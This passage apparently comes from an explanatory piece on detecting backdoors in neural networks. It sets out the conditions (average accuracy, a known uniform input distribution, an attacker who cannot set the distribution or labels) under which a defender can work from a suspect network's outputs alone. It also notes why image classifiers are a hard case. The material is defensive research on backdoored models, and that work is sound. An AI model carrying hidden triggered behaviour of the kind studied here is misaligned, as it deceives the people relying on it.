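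The conditions are strict. The suspect network must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples. The inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main results. The attacker must not control this distribution or the true labels. Above all, the labels must be close to one of these types of function.

In return, the defender needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't matter whether triggered and clean inputs share neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems. Image classifiers would be a hard case because, as Khaddaj and colleagues note, there is almost no formal description of how image data are distributed.
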